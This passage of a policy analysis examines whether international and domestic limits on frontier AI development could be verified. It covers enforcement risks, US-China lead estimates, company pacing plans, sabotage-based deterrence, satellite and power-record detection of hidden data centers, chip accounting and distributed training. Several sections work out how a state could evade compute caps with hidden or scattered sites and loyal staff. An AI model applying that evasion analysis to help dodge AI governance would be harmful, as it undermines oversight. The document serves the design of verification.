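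Most governments would also care who ends up in charge. If this one considered a world run by its rival as bad as extinction, and a shared world three-quarters as good as one it ran itself, it would tolerate about a 26 percent chance of cheating. If it thought a shared world only half as good, it would rush even if verification were perfect. In the earlier example, a search that found nothing left an 8 or 18 percent chance of cheating, depending on how good the search was. The original government and the one with the 26 percent limit could accept either figure, but the one that thought a shared world only half as good would not sign. Carlsmith acknowledges that some leaders may not believe in the danger and would rush whatever their rivals did.

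### The danger of enforcement that works

An older objection is that successful enforcement could itself be dangerous. A global halt might have to last for decades and cover every country. The institutions enforcing it would need the power to inspect buildings, restrict research and punish governments. If someone captured those institutions, people would have nowhere to escape to, and a tyranny could become permanent. Carlsmith supports efforts to restrain AI, but he worries that international restraint tends to concentrate power. He also doubts that something like a world government would be desirable, even if it made AI safer.

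Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but argue that the present course is riskier because AI used for surveillance, propaganda and policing could give a few people extreme power. They don't estimate either risk, so the comparison is a judgment.

The design of the agreement offers a little more reassurance. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the thresholds should exclude most household and personal use. It estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit of 16 H100s equals about 50 to 160 home computers. Governance decisions would at first need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, and a state could leave after 12 months' notice. These rules help protect the two governments from each other but give citizens much less protection from either one.

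The limits on research are harder to defend against this objection than the limits on chips. MIRI cites the American "born secret" doctrine of 1946, which classified certain nuclear knowledge from the moment anyone produced it. A similar rule for AI would affect what scientists may study and publish. As algorithms improved and dangerous training needed fewer chips, the agreement would depend more on limiting research.

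Critics can combine this objection with the doubts about detection and argue that any monitoring mild enough to be safe would be too weak to work. That would rule out every agreement only if no intermediate level of monitoring could be both safe and effective. This is a real possibility for MIRI's low cap, which covers clusters the size of a university laboratory's, but much less likely for a rule that applies only to sites with many thousands of chips.

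### What the objections leave standing

The mildest kind of agreement already exists between the United States and China, which agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these as confidence-building measures, with no verification or enforcement. Daley's cycle can't begin, because neither side is asking to inspect anything. Amir favors crisis channels because each country benefits from them whatever the other does. Dodge and Hochberg would probably still object, because they regard multilateral rules on AI as a diversion at best.

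A duty to declare large training runs is more exposed to Daley's argument, every step of which applies because he designed it around that case. But such a duty can tolerate more doubt about compliance than a halt can. A country that hides a run instead of declaring it surprises a rival that is still developing its own models, whereas a country that hides one during a halt may overtake everyone who stopped. The same detection rate could therefore be good enough for a declaration duty and far too low for a halt.

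MIRI also suggests starting with milder steps. The two countries would first track chips at home and share limited information, and would later notify each other of major training runs. They would then negotiate verifiable limits while testing the verification methods together. Nuclear verification grew in a similar way, and Baker notes that all of its strongest systems followed weaker ones. But Daley warns that scientists needed two decades to test methods for the later comprehensive test ban, which he thinks is far too long for AI.

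A modest agreement can also replace the stronger one it was meant to lead to. The partial test ban of 1963, which the Senate approved by 80 votes to 19, ended the superpowers' tests in the atmosphere, but Burr and Montford conclude that it helped them develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. A duty to declare training runs could similarly keep each government well informed about the other's progress toward superintelligence without obliging either to slow down.

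## The view that a plan should not depend on full verification

A government that doubts it could verify compliance with a treaty still has ways to slow AI down. It could restrain its own companies for as long as its lead over other countries allows, or it could threaten to disrupt any rival project that looked too dangerous. Neither approach needs a rival's signature or foreign inspectors, but part of the verification problem remains because the government must still know roughly what its rivals are building.

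### Slowing down at home

By the count of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) sets out four ways to begin with American companies alone. Plan A put an international deal first, but the group now thinks it may be better to start at home, and that the US government could do so with almost no preparation.

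| Option | Rule | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies stop improving frontier models, for example by spending all their compute on inference for outside customers | Whether the inference really serves customers |
| Compute shares | At least 70 percent of compute goes to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research that companies publish | The size of each share, and whether the research appears |
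| Waiting period | Companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier | Which uses of a model count as AI research |
| Risk limit | Each company keeps its existential risk below a ceiling, such as 1 percent a month | The risk itself, which independent assessors estimate |

The pause would be a stopgap. The government would then choose one of the two middle options, and adopt the risk limit once competent assessors existed.

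Compute shares of 70 and 25 percent would leave companies 5 percent for making their models more capable. Most research projects involve both safety and capability work, so regulators would struggle to tell the two apart. The rule relies on publication instead, so a company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay the full cost and give its competitors the results. Companies might also get customers to generate training data for them, so the companies would have to agree not to buy such data.

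The risk limit is the most ambitious option and the hardest to apply. In the group's example, racing ahead carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and the limit reduces this to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40 percent after about 17 months. If slower development took 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of 60 percent. A regulator would therefore have to lower the monthly limit as the companies slowed down, using risk estimates that nobody yet knows how to make well.

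By December the group had decided against this option for the time being. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, favors caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. He also wants the United States to pause that research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. The United States would resume the research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and it would then proceed as slowly as it could without losing.

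Domestic measures are much easier to verify than a treaty because a government can put auditors inside its own companies, protect whistleblowers and punish false reports. The AI Futures Project considers embedded auditors sufficient at home, partly because a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centers. A foreign state might well do so, so an international version would need more than auditors.

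### How long the American lead would last

A country can slow down alone only until its rivals catch up. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that Chinese AI is 6 to 7 months behind the American frontier, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow American work.

The smaller figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, measured by public release. American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so the analysis suggests adding two months to the American lead. The headline figures appear to leave out that adjustment, which would bring the gap to about nine months.

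The larger figure depends on an IFP estimate that starts from compute. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That leaves a present gap of about 6.5 months, close to Epoch's figure of seven. Adding the 6.5 months recovered through distillation to Epoch's figure gives the gap of 13 to 14 months without American help.

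The two methods roughly agree, which is encouraging, but there is little evidence on how much distillation helps. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following is larger than 6.5 months. A company that waits can buy the same training data for much less, copy techniques that others have proven, or steal secrets. The analysis calls this "drafting," after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

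These figures allow a rough estimate of how long a complete American halt could last. At their present pace, Chinese laboratories would catch up in about seven months. But some of that pace comes from new American models, and a halt would end the supply. If everything they had already copied did not help them go further, they would need 13 or 14 months. The AI Futures Project puts the raw lead at 4 to 8 months and thinks China would take about a year to catch up, which is between the two estimates above.

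The United States could not safely halt for the whole year, because it would have no lead left when development resumed. If it wanted to restart four months before China caught up, it could halt for about eight months.

The United States could slow down for longer than it could stop. A sixteenfold advantage in compute is four doublings, so on IFP's figures each doubling is worth a little over three months. American laboratories that halved their research compute would eventually give up about three months of the 13-month advantage. If they cut research from half of their compute to 5 percent, they would have only 1.6 times as much research compute as their Chinese rivals, and the advantage would shrink to about two months. This simple calculation ignores that slower American progress would also leave China less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would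 erase much of the lead but probably not all of it. That seems right for moderate limits, but much less certain for the 70 and 25 percent shares if they lasted for years.

Delaying public releases would do less to narrow the gap with Chinese laboratories. If companies held each new model back for six months, those laboratories would also wait six months longer for a model to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. But the companies would still develop more powerful models internally, so the delay would give testers more time without slowing the technology.

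A government could also try to lengthen the lead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claims that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic has early evidence of a 90 to 99 percent cut in the data that distillers collect, but expects them to find ways around its defenses. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to protect its coding work, because customers can still see the actions it takes.

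A longer lead could make a later agreement harder to reach, since China has little reason to accept a deal that fixes it in second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, recognizes this and argues that Washington should use the threat of "throttling" to win a deal that restrains both sides. That might persuade China to negotiate, but each government would still have to check that the other was complying.

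Even without a deal, the United States would have to keep watching China so that it could notice in time if its own lead was disappearing, though it would not need to prove that China was obeying a rule. Comparisons of released models cannot reveal a state project that releases nothing. If the true US lead were four months and Chinese laboratories kept their pace, they would catch up halfway through an eight-month pause.

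### Preparing before deciding

IFP's researchers are not sure that slowing down would do more good than harm. Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for preparing anyway, with measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research proves less dangerous than many fear. It says the measures should also avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, disadvantaging cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator that is easy to misuse.

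Verification is one of the seven areas that meet these tests. IFP wants the US government to use its new AI dialogue with China to draw up guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical skills together, and none of these steps would commit anyone to a pause.

If a pause became necessary, Fist and colleagues would have the government set thresholds for dangerous automation. Companies that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues say this would be impossible without preparation, while the AI Futures Project thinks a simple pause could begin almost at once. Both could be right, because the simple pause needs only a crude check on how companies use their compute.

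The estimates of China's lag strengthen the case for preparing early. If the equipment for Plan A's international deal took one or two years to develop, an eight-month American pause would end before the equipment was ready, unless engineers had already started work on it. A government that hoped to turn its own pause into a treaty would therefore have to fund this work before pausing.

### Two company proposals

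On November 30, 2026, the heads of two leading American AI companies published their own plans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants a law that slows development instead. The law's five principles are risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier.

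The speed limit is a shorter version of the AI Futures Project's waiting period. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. For the fifth principle, a law could limit the compute that companies use to develop new capabilities, or block models that reach a given capability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). This option avoids a fixed compute limit but requires regulators to measure capabilities and judge safeguards.

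Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law. It postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its parameters against theft. It will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

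The AI Futures Project's model suggests that these measures would gain little time. Lifland reports that a 60- to 90-day waiting period, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The figures are uncertain, but they suggest that the United States could adopt Amodei's waiting period without using up its lead.

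Outsiders cannot directly check even this small delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The evaluators it has begun to admit could in principle check the rest, which is a good reason to make their access a legal requirement.

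A few hours later, OpenAI published its plan, *People must remain in control of the future*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want to keep building smarter AI but limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people." The limit would rise as safety methods improved, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

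OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the score is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the plan names no one to verify compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the limits. Altman and Brockman themselves argue that a laboratory that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are doing the same. Countries in a treaty face the same problem on a larger scale, but within one country a law like the one Amodei proposes could largely solve it.

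Neither plan would restrain a company in another country. A country that slows down alone avoids foreign inspections but gains only a small part of the time a treaty could provide. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades, compared with about a year if the United States acts alone. Lifland believes it would take many years to make the risk very low, so he sees an American slowdown as a step toward a treaty, not a substitute for one. Amodei expects good choices to make the risk very small and puts much less weight on an agreement with China. If Lifland is right about how long alignment will take, even a 24-month lead would be too short.

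### Threatening to disrupt a dangerous project

Deterrence would restrain the rival too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) expect that a state would sabotage a rival's project before letting it achieve dominance through AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to physical attacks on data centers. If every major power expects sabotage, none gains much by rushing toward superintelligence, even without a signed agreement.

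The threat works only if the other side believes that someone would notice its project. Detection does not have to be perfect, because a government that starts a secret project cannot be sure it will stay secret. If a government would gain as much from finishing the project as it would lose if a rival destroyed it, a chance of discovery above 50 percent would be enough to deter it. If the gain were four times the loss, the chance would have to be above 80 percent. Leaders who expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might value success far more than that, so deterrence would be weakest against the governments that most wanted to race.

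The threatening state would also have to know whether a data center hosts a dangerous project, which is hard to tell from outside. If one large site in ten hosted such a project, and intelligence raised an alarm at 80 percent of those sites and 20 percent of the harmless ones, only about 31 percent of the alarms would be correct. An inspector who followed up a false alarm would waste a visit, but a state that acted on one would attack a harmless data center, perhaps in a country with nuclear weapons. In this respect, deterrence needs better evidence than a treaty does and has fewer ways to get it.

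Deterrence also offers little protection against a project that is small or well hidden. The state would have to find the project early enough to stop it, and destroying the chips would not erase an algorithm the researchers had already discovered. Deterrence is therefore most plausible while dangerous training still needs enormous, conspicuous sites.

The two approaches in this section also conflict over security. An American pause is safer if China cannot steal American models, which is one reason Anthropic delayed its training run. But deterrence is more stable if each side can see enough of the other's work to know that it need not attack. Keeping every spy out of American laboratories would protect the American lead but leave Beijing to guess what was happening inside. To combine the two approaches, the United States would have to show China some evidence about its projects while protecting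 the models, which is much the same task that treaty negotiators face.

Plan A uses a form of deterrence inside an agreement. A long slowdown would leave large amounts of compute that nobody was using to develop new capabilities, and if the agreement collapsed, governments could suddenly use all of it to race. In response, the AI Futures Project proposed "mutually assured compute destruction". The threat to destroy compute is more credible under Plan A than against an unknown site, because each government would already know where nearly all of the other's chips were. They would know this through monitoring, which deterrence on its own is supposed to make unnecessary.

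Deterrence lacks a treaty's agreed rules and peaceful way to settle suspicions. Governments could disagree about which projects were dangerous enough to attack, and a country that wanted to prove its innocence would have no inspectors to invite. Threatening to stop a project also does not set a schedule for safety research, since each side may keep advancing to just below the point where it expects an attack.

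## Can hidden data centers and scattered chips be found?

A treaty inspectorate and a government planning sabotage would both need to find computers that a rival had not declared. The difficulty depends mostly on the size of the site and whether anyone is hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can usually find an unconcealed site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts (MW), but that their chances drop sharply below that size. If a government conceals its sites, nobody can rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

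### Why small sites look ordinary

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and cooling equipment best distinguishes a data center from other buildings. A building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents may cover only about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would look odd in a satellite image.

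A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site of 100 fits inside a 12-meter container, with the kind of packaged air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but they too show only the outside of a building, and a government can close its airspace to them.

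Electricity records also become less useful as data centers get smaller. A data center draws a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A steady load of 10 MW is easy to see, but it could also belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. A load of 0.1 MW could belong to any of millions of ordinary customers. The method also needs the electricity company's help, and a state could generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

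Koopmanschap and Barten expect little from the other technical methods. A training cluster's distinctive network traffic stays inside the building. Vibration sensors can help with underground sites, but someone has to place them nearby, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider the seabed a possible hiding place, but a less likely one than underground or disguised sites on land.

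### How firm the 10 MW line is

The 10 MW figure comes from one open-source study, Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. The test therefore does not show where between 3.2 and 10 MW the program begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect.

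The line could also be too optimistic, because recognizing a data center in a given image is easier than searching a whole country for one. The Federation of American Scientists report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery mainly for following construction at known sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. It warns that even sites of that size may look too generic for analysts to identify without knowing where to look. Epoch AI finds its candidates through news, permits and existing databases before it studies images. It told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that it can miss obscure sites and that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a lot of AI compute. Those sites were not necessarily being hidden. For an open-source search that starts with no leads, the practical limit may therefore be closer to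 100 MW than to 10 MW.

More efficient chips would also let a hidden site hold more computing power without drawing more electricity, but only if new chips could reach it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6 times a year. After five years at that rate, a 10 MW site could hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

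### The innocent suspects

Searchers also have to avoid accusing too many innocent owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that draw more than 0.1 MW. If an automated screen wrongly flagged 1 percent of the ordinary ones, it would flag 100 to 300 innocent sites. If the world contained two hidden AI sites and the screen caught both, at best about 2 percent of its alarms would be correct.

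Inspectors would then have to visit the suspected sites. Rahman's 2026 MIRI study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that the United States and Russia used to carry out 18 short-notice inspections of nuclear facilities a year. At that pace, inspecting 100 to 300 sites would take 5 to 17 years, which could be long enough for a violator to finish several training runs.

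The problem is far smaller for large sites. The same estimate puts the number of data centers above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325, so the same screen would wrongly flag between 3 and 13, and inspectors could visit them all within a year. The number would be much higher if the search covered sites as small as 0.1 MW and other buildings with similar loads. Among a million buildings, an error rate of 1 percent would wrongly flag 10,000.

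Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with electricity records, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. If the two methods made independent mistakes and each wrongly flagged 1 percent of sites, both would wrongly flag only one to three of the 10,000 to 30,000 data centers. But requiring both methods to flag a site would also miss more hidden data centers. If each method caught 80 percent of them, both would flag only 64 percent. The mistakes may also not be independent, because a cold-storage warehouse has both heavy cooling and a steady electricity load, so both methods could wrongly flag it.

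False alarms could waste inspectors' time and damage the agreement. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical error as a deliberate violation. The warning concerns equipment in declared data centers, but it applies at least as strongly to a demand to search a building that turns out to be a hospital.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

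Monitors could also trace each chip that manufacturers have sold. Baker and colleagues think that a well-hidden site would be hard to find with inspections and images, but that chain-of-custody checks and whistleblowers could reveal even fairly small clusters of chips. Suppliers of other specialized data center equipment could provide further leads.

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figure of 20.2 million chips from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of them (78 percent) to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese companies that Epoch counts as a group, and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That remaining million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

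The unit is probably H100-equivalents, not individual chips, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It estimates that only about 16 million were running by then, since chips take time to install.

The 78 percent looks less impressive without the biggest owners. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 (about 14.3 million of the 20.2 million). If both figures describe the same stock, Epoch could name the owners of only about a quarter of the rest. A secret project is much more likely to use chips from that remainder than chips from five large American companies that publish accounts.

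Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't cover locations, and it leaves out smuggled chips and manufacturers' unsold stock. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch had identified facilities holding only 15 percent of the total, or about 3 million. Its catalog, *Data Centers*, has since grown to 96 sites. The five with the most computing power alone hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, though these are the easiest sites in the world to find.

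Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. If the total stock of AI chips has grown as fast as sales, it will reach the equivalent of about 50 million H100s by the end of 2026. The 2025 breakdown of owners is therefore well out of date, and verifying a treaty signed now would mean locating more than twice as many chips.

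To rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips in a stock of 20.2 million, monitors would have to account for 99.5 percent of the stock. Ruling out a cluster of 10,000 would take 99.95 percent. Even if Koopmanschap and Barten are right that only a million chips would remain unaccounted for, monitors would have accounted for only about 95 percent. The 98.5 percent in Plan A would leave about 300,000 chips unaccounted for.

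Errors in the total matter just as much. A 1 percent error in Epoch's estimate would amount to 200,000 chips, twice as many as in a cluster that could threaten the highest caps. Epoch works from company accounts and analysts' estimates. A treaty body could do better with factory records and serial numbers, especially for new chips. For chips sold years ago, it would also depend on the records of everyone who had resold them.

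### Which caps a hidden site could break

How much a hidden site matters depends on how quickly it could break a compute cap. The times in the table are based on each chip performing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is about half the H100's rated speed in the MIRI plan, and about a quarter of the 1,979 trillion operations per second that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives for the H100's fastest 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assumed twice this useful speed in their example, which would cut all the times in the table by half.

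| Chips at the site | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 230 days | 6 years | 630 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 23 days | 230 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | 6 hours | 2 days | 230 days |

A hidden site with a thousand chips could break MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three weeks. The chips would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price, and the site would be a tenth of the smallest size that satellites can reliably pick out. It could reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure from Al Ramiah and colleagues, in under eight months.

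The cap of 10²⁷ in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan is much harder to break from one hidden site. Ten thousand chips would need about six years, and Rahman argues that nobody would choose such a long run, because a developer who starts later with better chips, better algorithms or more money can overtake the earlier run. He estimates that at current rates of progress, no run should last longer than about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed that progress greatly, the limit would rise to about two years.

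Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP within two years would take about 32,000 chips, which would cost around $1 billion and draw more than 30 MW. Searchers would probably notice such a site if nobody concealed it, but Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites in this size range. With 100,000 chips the violator could finish in about 230 days, but would have a much larger site to hide. Detection therefore gives the highest caps some protection, at least until better algorithms let smaller runs produce equally dangerous models, but it gives MIRI's cap almost none.

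Proposed limits on capacity also differ in how easily violations could be found. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan set limits of about 10,000 and 100,000 chips, and searchers have some chance of finding a cluster above either limit before it finishes a training run. MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster is 16 H100-equivalents, more than 600 times smaller than a cluster at the 10 MW line, so enforcing it would depend almost entirely on chip records and informants.

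### Splitting the work among many sites

A violator might not need a large site. In distributed training, many separate sites train one model together over the internet. Chips in an ordinary data center constantly exchange results over very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before exchanging a compressed summary of the changes, so a normal internet connection may be enough.

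Public projects have advanced quickly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reported that startups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents. By the following March, *Covenant-72B* (2026) had reported a model of 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) using machines that could join or leave at any time. By Rahman's figures, the training took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, almost half of MIRI's cap, and produced a model about as good as Meta's Llama 2 of similar size.

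*Agora* (2026) describes a similar system that could eventually use thousands of consumer devices. In tests on models of about a billion parameters, training still worked when some machines were ten times as capable as others. Monitors would have particular trouble with consumer hardware, because the chip counts and most tracking proposals cover only specialized AI chips. But these projects were open to volunteers, so they show that distributed training works, but not that anyone could keep it secret.

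Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a well-funded violator could do if every site stayed within MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. He assumed ordinary internet connections and a training run of up to two years. The last column below shows how much compute an efficient single cluster would need to train an equally good model.

| Training compute reached | Sites | Cost of hardware | Compute for an equally good model at one site |
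|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that a violator could cross every threshold in existing or proposed rules with hardware below every proposed monitoring limit. That holds for thresholds up to 10²⁶ FLOP, but Rahman's table doesn't cover the two plans with the highest caps, which allow 10²⁷ FLOP.

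The last column also suggests that very small sites are a poor way to train the most powerful models. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP costs more than 120 times as much but yields only about three times as much useful compute. This is mostly because a small site has room for only a small model, and training it for longer brings diminishing gains. Rahman thinks his method exaggerates this loss when the extra training is moderate, but at 10²⁶ FLOP the model gets about 50 times as much training data as is efficient for its size.

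The larger estimates are also the least certain. Rahman fitted the main parts of his simulator to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of a model, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. He considers it a robust finding that distributed training can cross the current thresholds, but considers the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP substantially uncertain.

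### Would anyone notice the network?

MIRI argues that such a network would be very hard to keep secret. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which summarized Rahman's research before he published it, acknowledges a gap in the original agreement. The agreement already banned networks of small clusters that worked together, but if inspectors found one cluster, its owner could deny that it was part of a network. MIRI therefore decided to require registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if its chips were slower.

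According to MIRI, the new rule would nearly double a violator's costs and require five times as many sites. Rahman's later paper also estimates a fivefold increase in sites, but finds that reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would cost only about 50 percent more. By his estimate, such a run would then need about 170 sites and $46 million. That is little money for a government, so the rule would have to deter governments by making them more likely to be caught.

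MIRI expects a hidden network to be exposed for three reasons. The initial search for existing chips would leave few for a violator to use, technicians might report the project, and an inspector who found one site might find evidence of the others. A report would be much more likely if more people were involved. If two people worked at each site and each had a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report within two years would be about 75 percent for a network of 34 sites, and a report would be almost certain for one of 170.

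A state could choose loyal staff and threaten their families. If each person had only a 0.1 percent chance of reporting per year, the chance of exposure would be about 13 percent for the 34 sites and about 50 percent for the 170 sites. These rates are invented, and some technicians might serve several sites or not know what the machines were for. Still, the estimates suggest that the memory rule could help considerably against a state, even though the money would not stop it.

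The argument is weakest for MIRI's own cap. MIRI says an illegal network would need tens of thousands of sites, but Rahman's largest example has fewer than 5,000, and reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes only two sites. If four people knew about the project and each had a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, it would stay hidden more than 90 percent of the time. MIRI's safety margin allows for some violations of this kind, but not for many violators going well beyond the cap.

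Rahman's ratings of the countermeasures are more cautious than MIRI's conclusion:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Limit on unregistered memory | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

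No measure rates higher than medium against a state. The best one, a chip registry with location checks, needs features that most existing chips lack and that owners often cannot add later. Inspectors would need to visit many suspected sites at once, because training that uses some newer methods can continue after losing a few sites. Rahman still thinks the measures would work together, supported by ordinary intelligence. That is reasonable for a network of several hundred sites, but he doesn't estimate how often the combination would catch a state.

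The more serious threat to a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is probably a network of medium-sized sites. Rahman finds that efficiency falls much less if each site can be larger than 16 H100-equivalents. A violator with 100,000 chips might divide them among 100 sites of 1,000, each drawing about 1 MW and looking much like a hotel or a supermarket from above. With all the chips at a single site, the run would take 230 days. Rahman estimates that dividing a 10²⁵ run among much smaller sites would roughly triple its length. If the penalty were the same here, the run would take just under two years.

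Satellites would be of little use against that network, but the violator would still have to acquire 100,000 chips for about $3 billion and staff 100 sites. Purchase records, chip registries and informants are therefore better defenses than satellites, even for the highest caps. Governments would have to start building those records before a treaty took effect, because every chip that disappears before then adds to the stock that monitors must later find.

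## Can monitored data centers and laboratories be held to their declarations?

Inspectors know where the chips in a declared data center are, but they still have to learn what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues divide this into three questions: whether the site did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, and whether the site also did work it did not declare. A violator would exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering, so good answers to two of them do not make up for a poor answer to the third.

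### Accounting for chip hours

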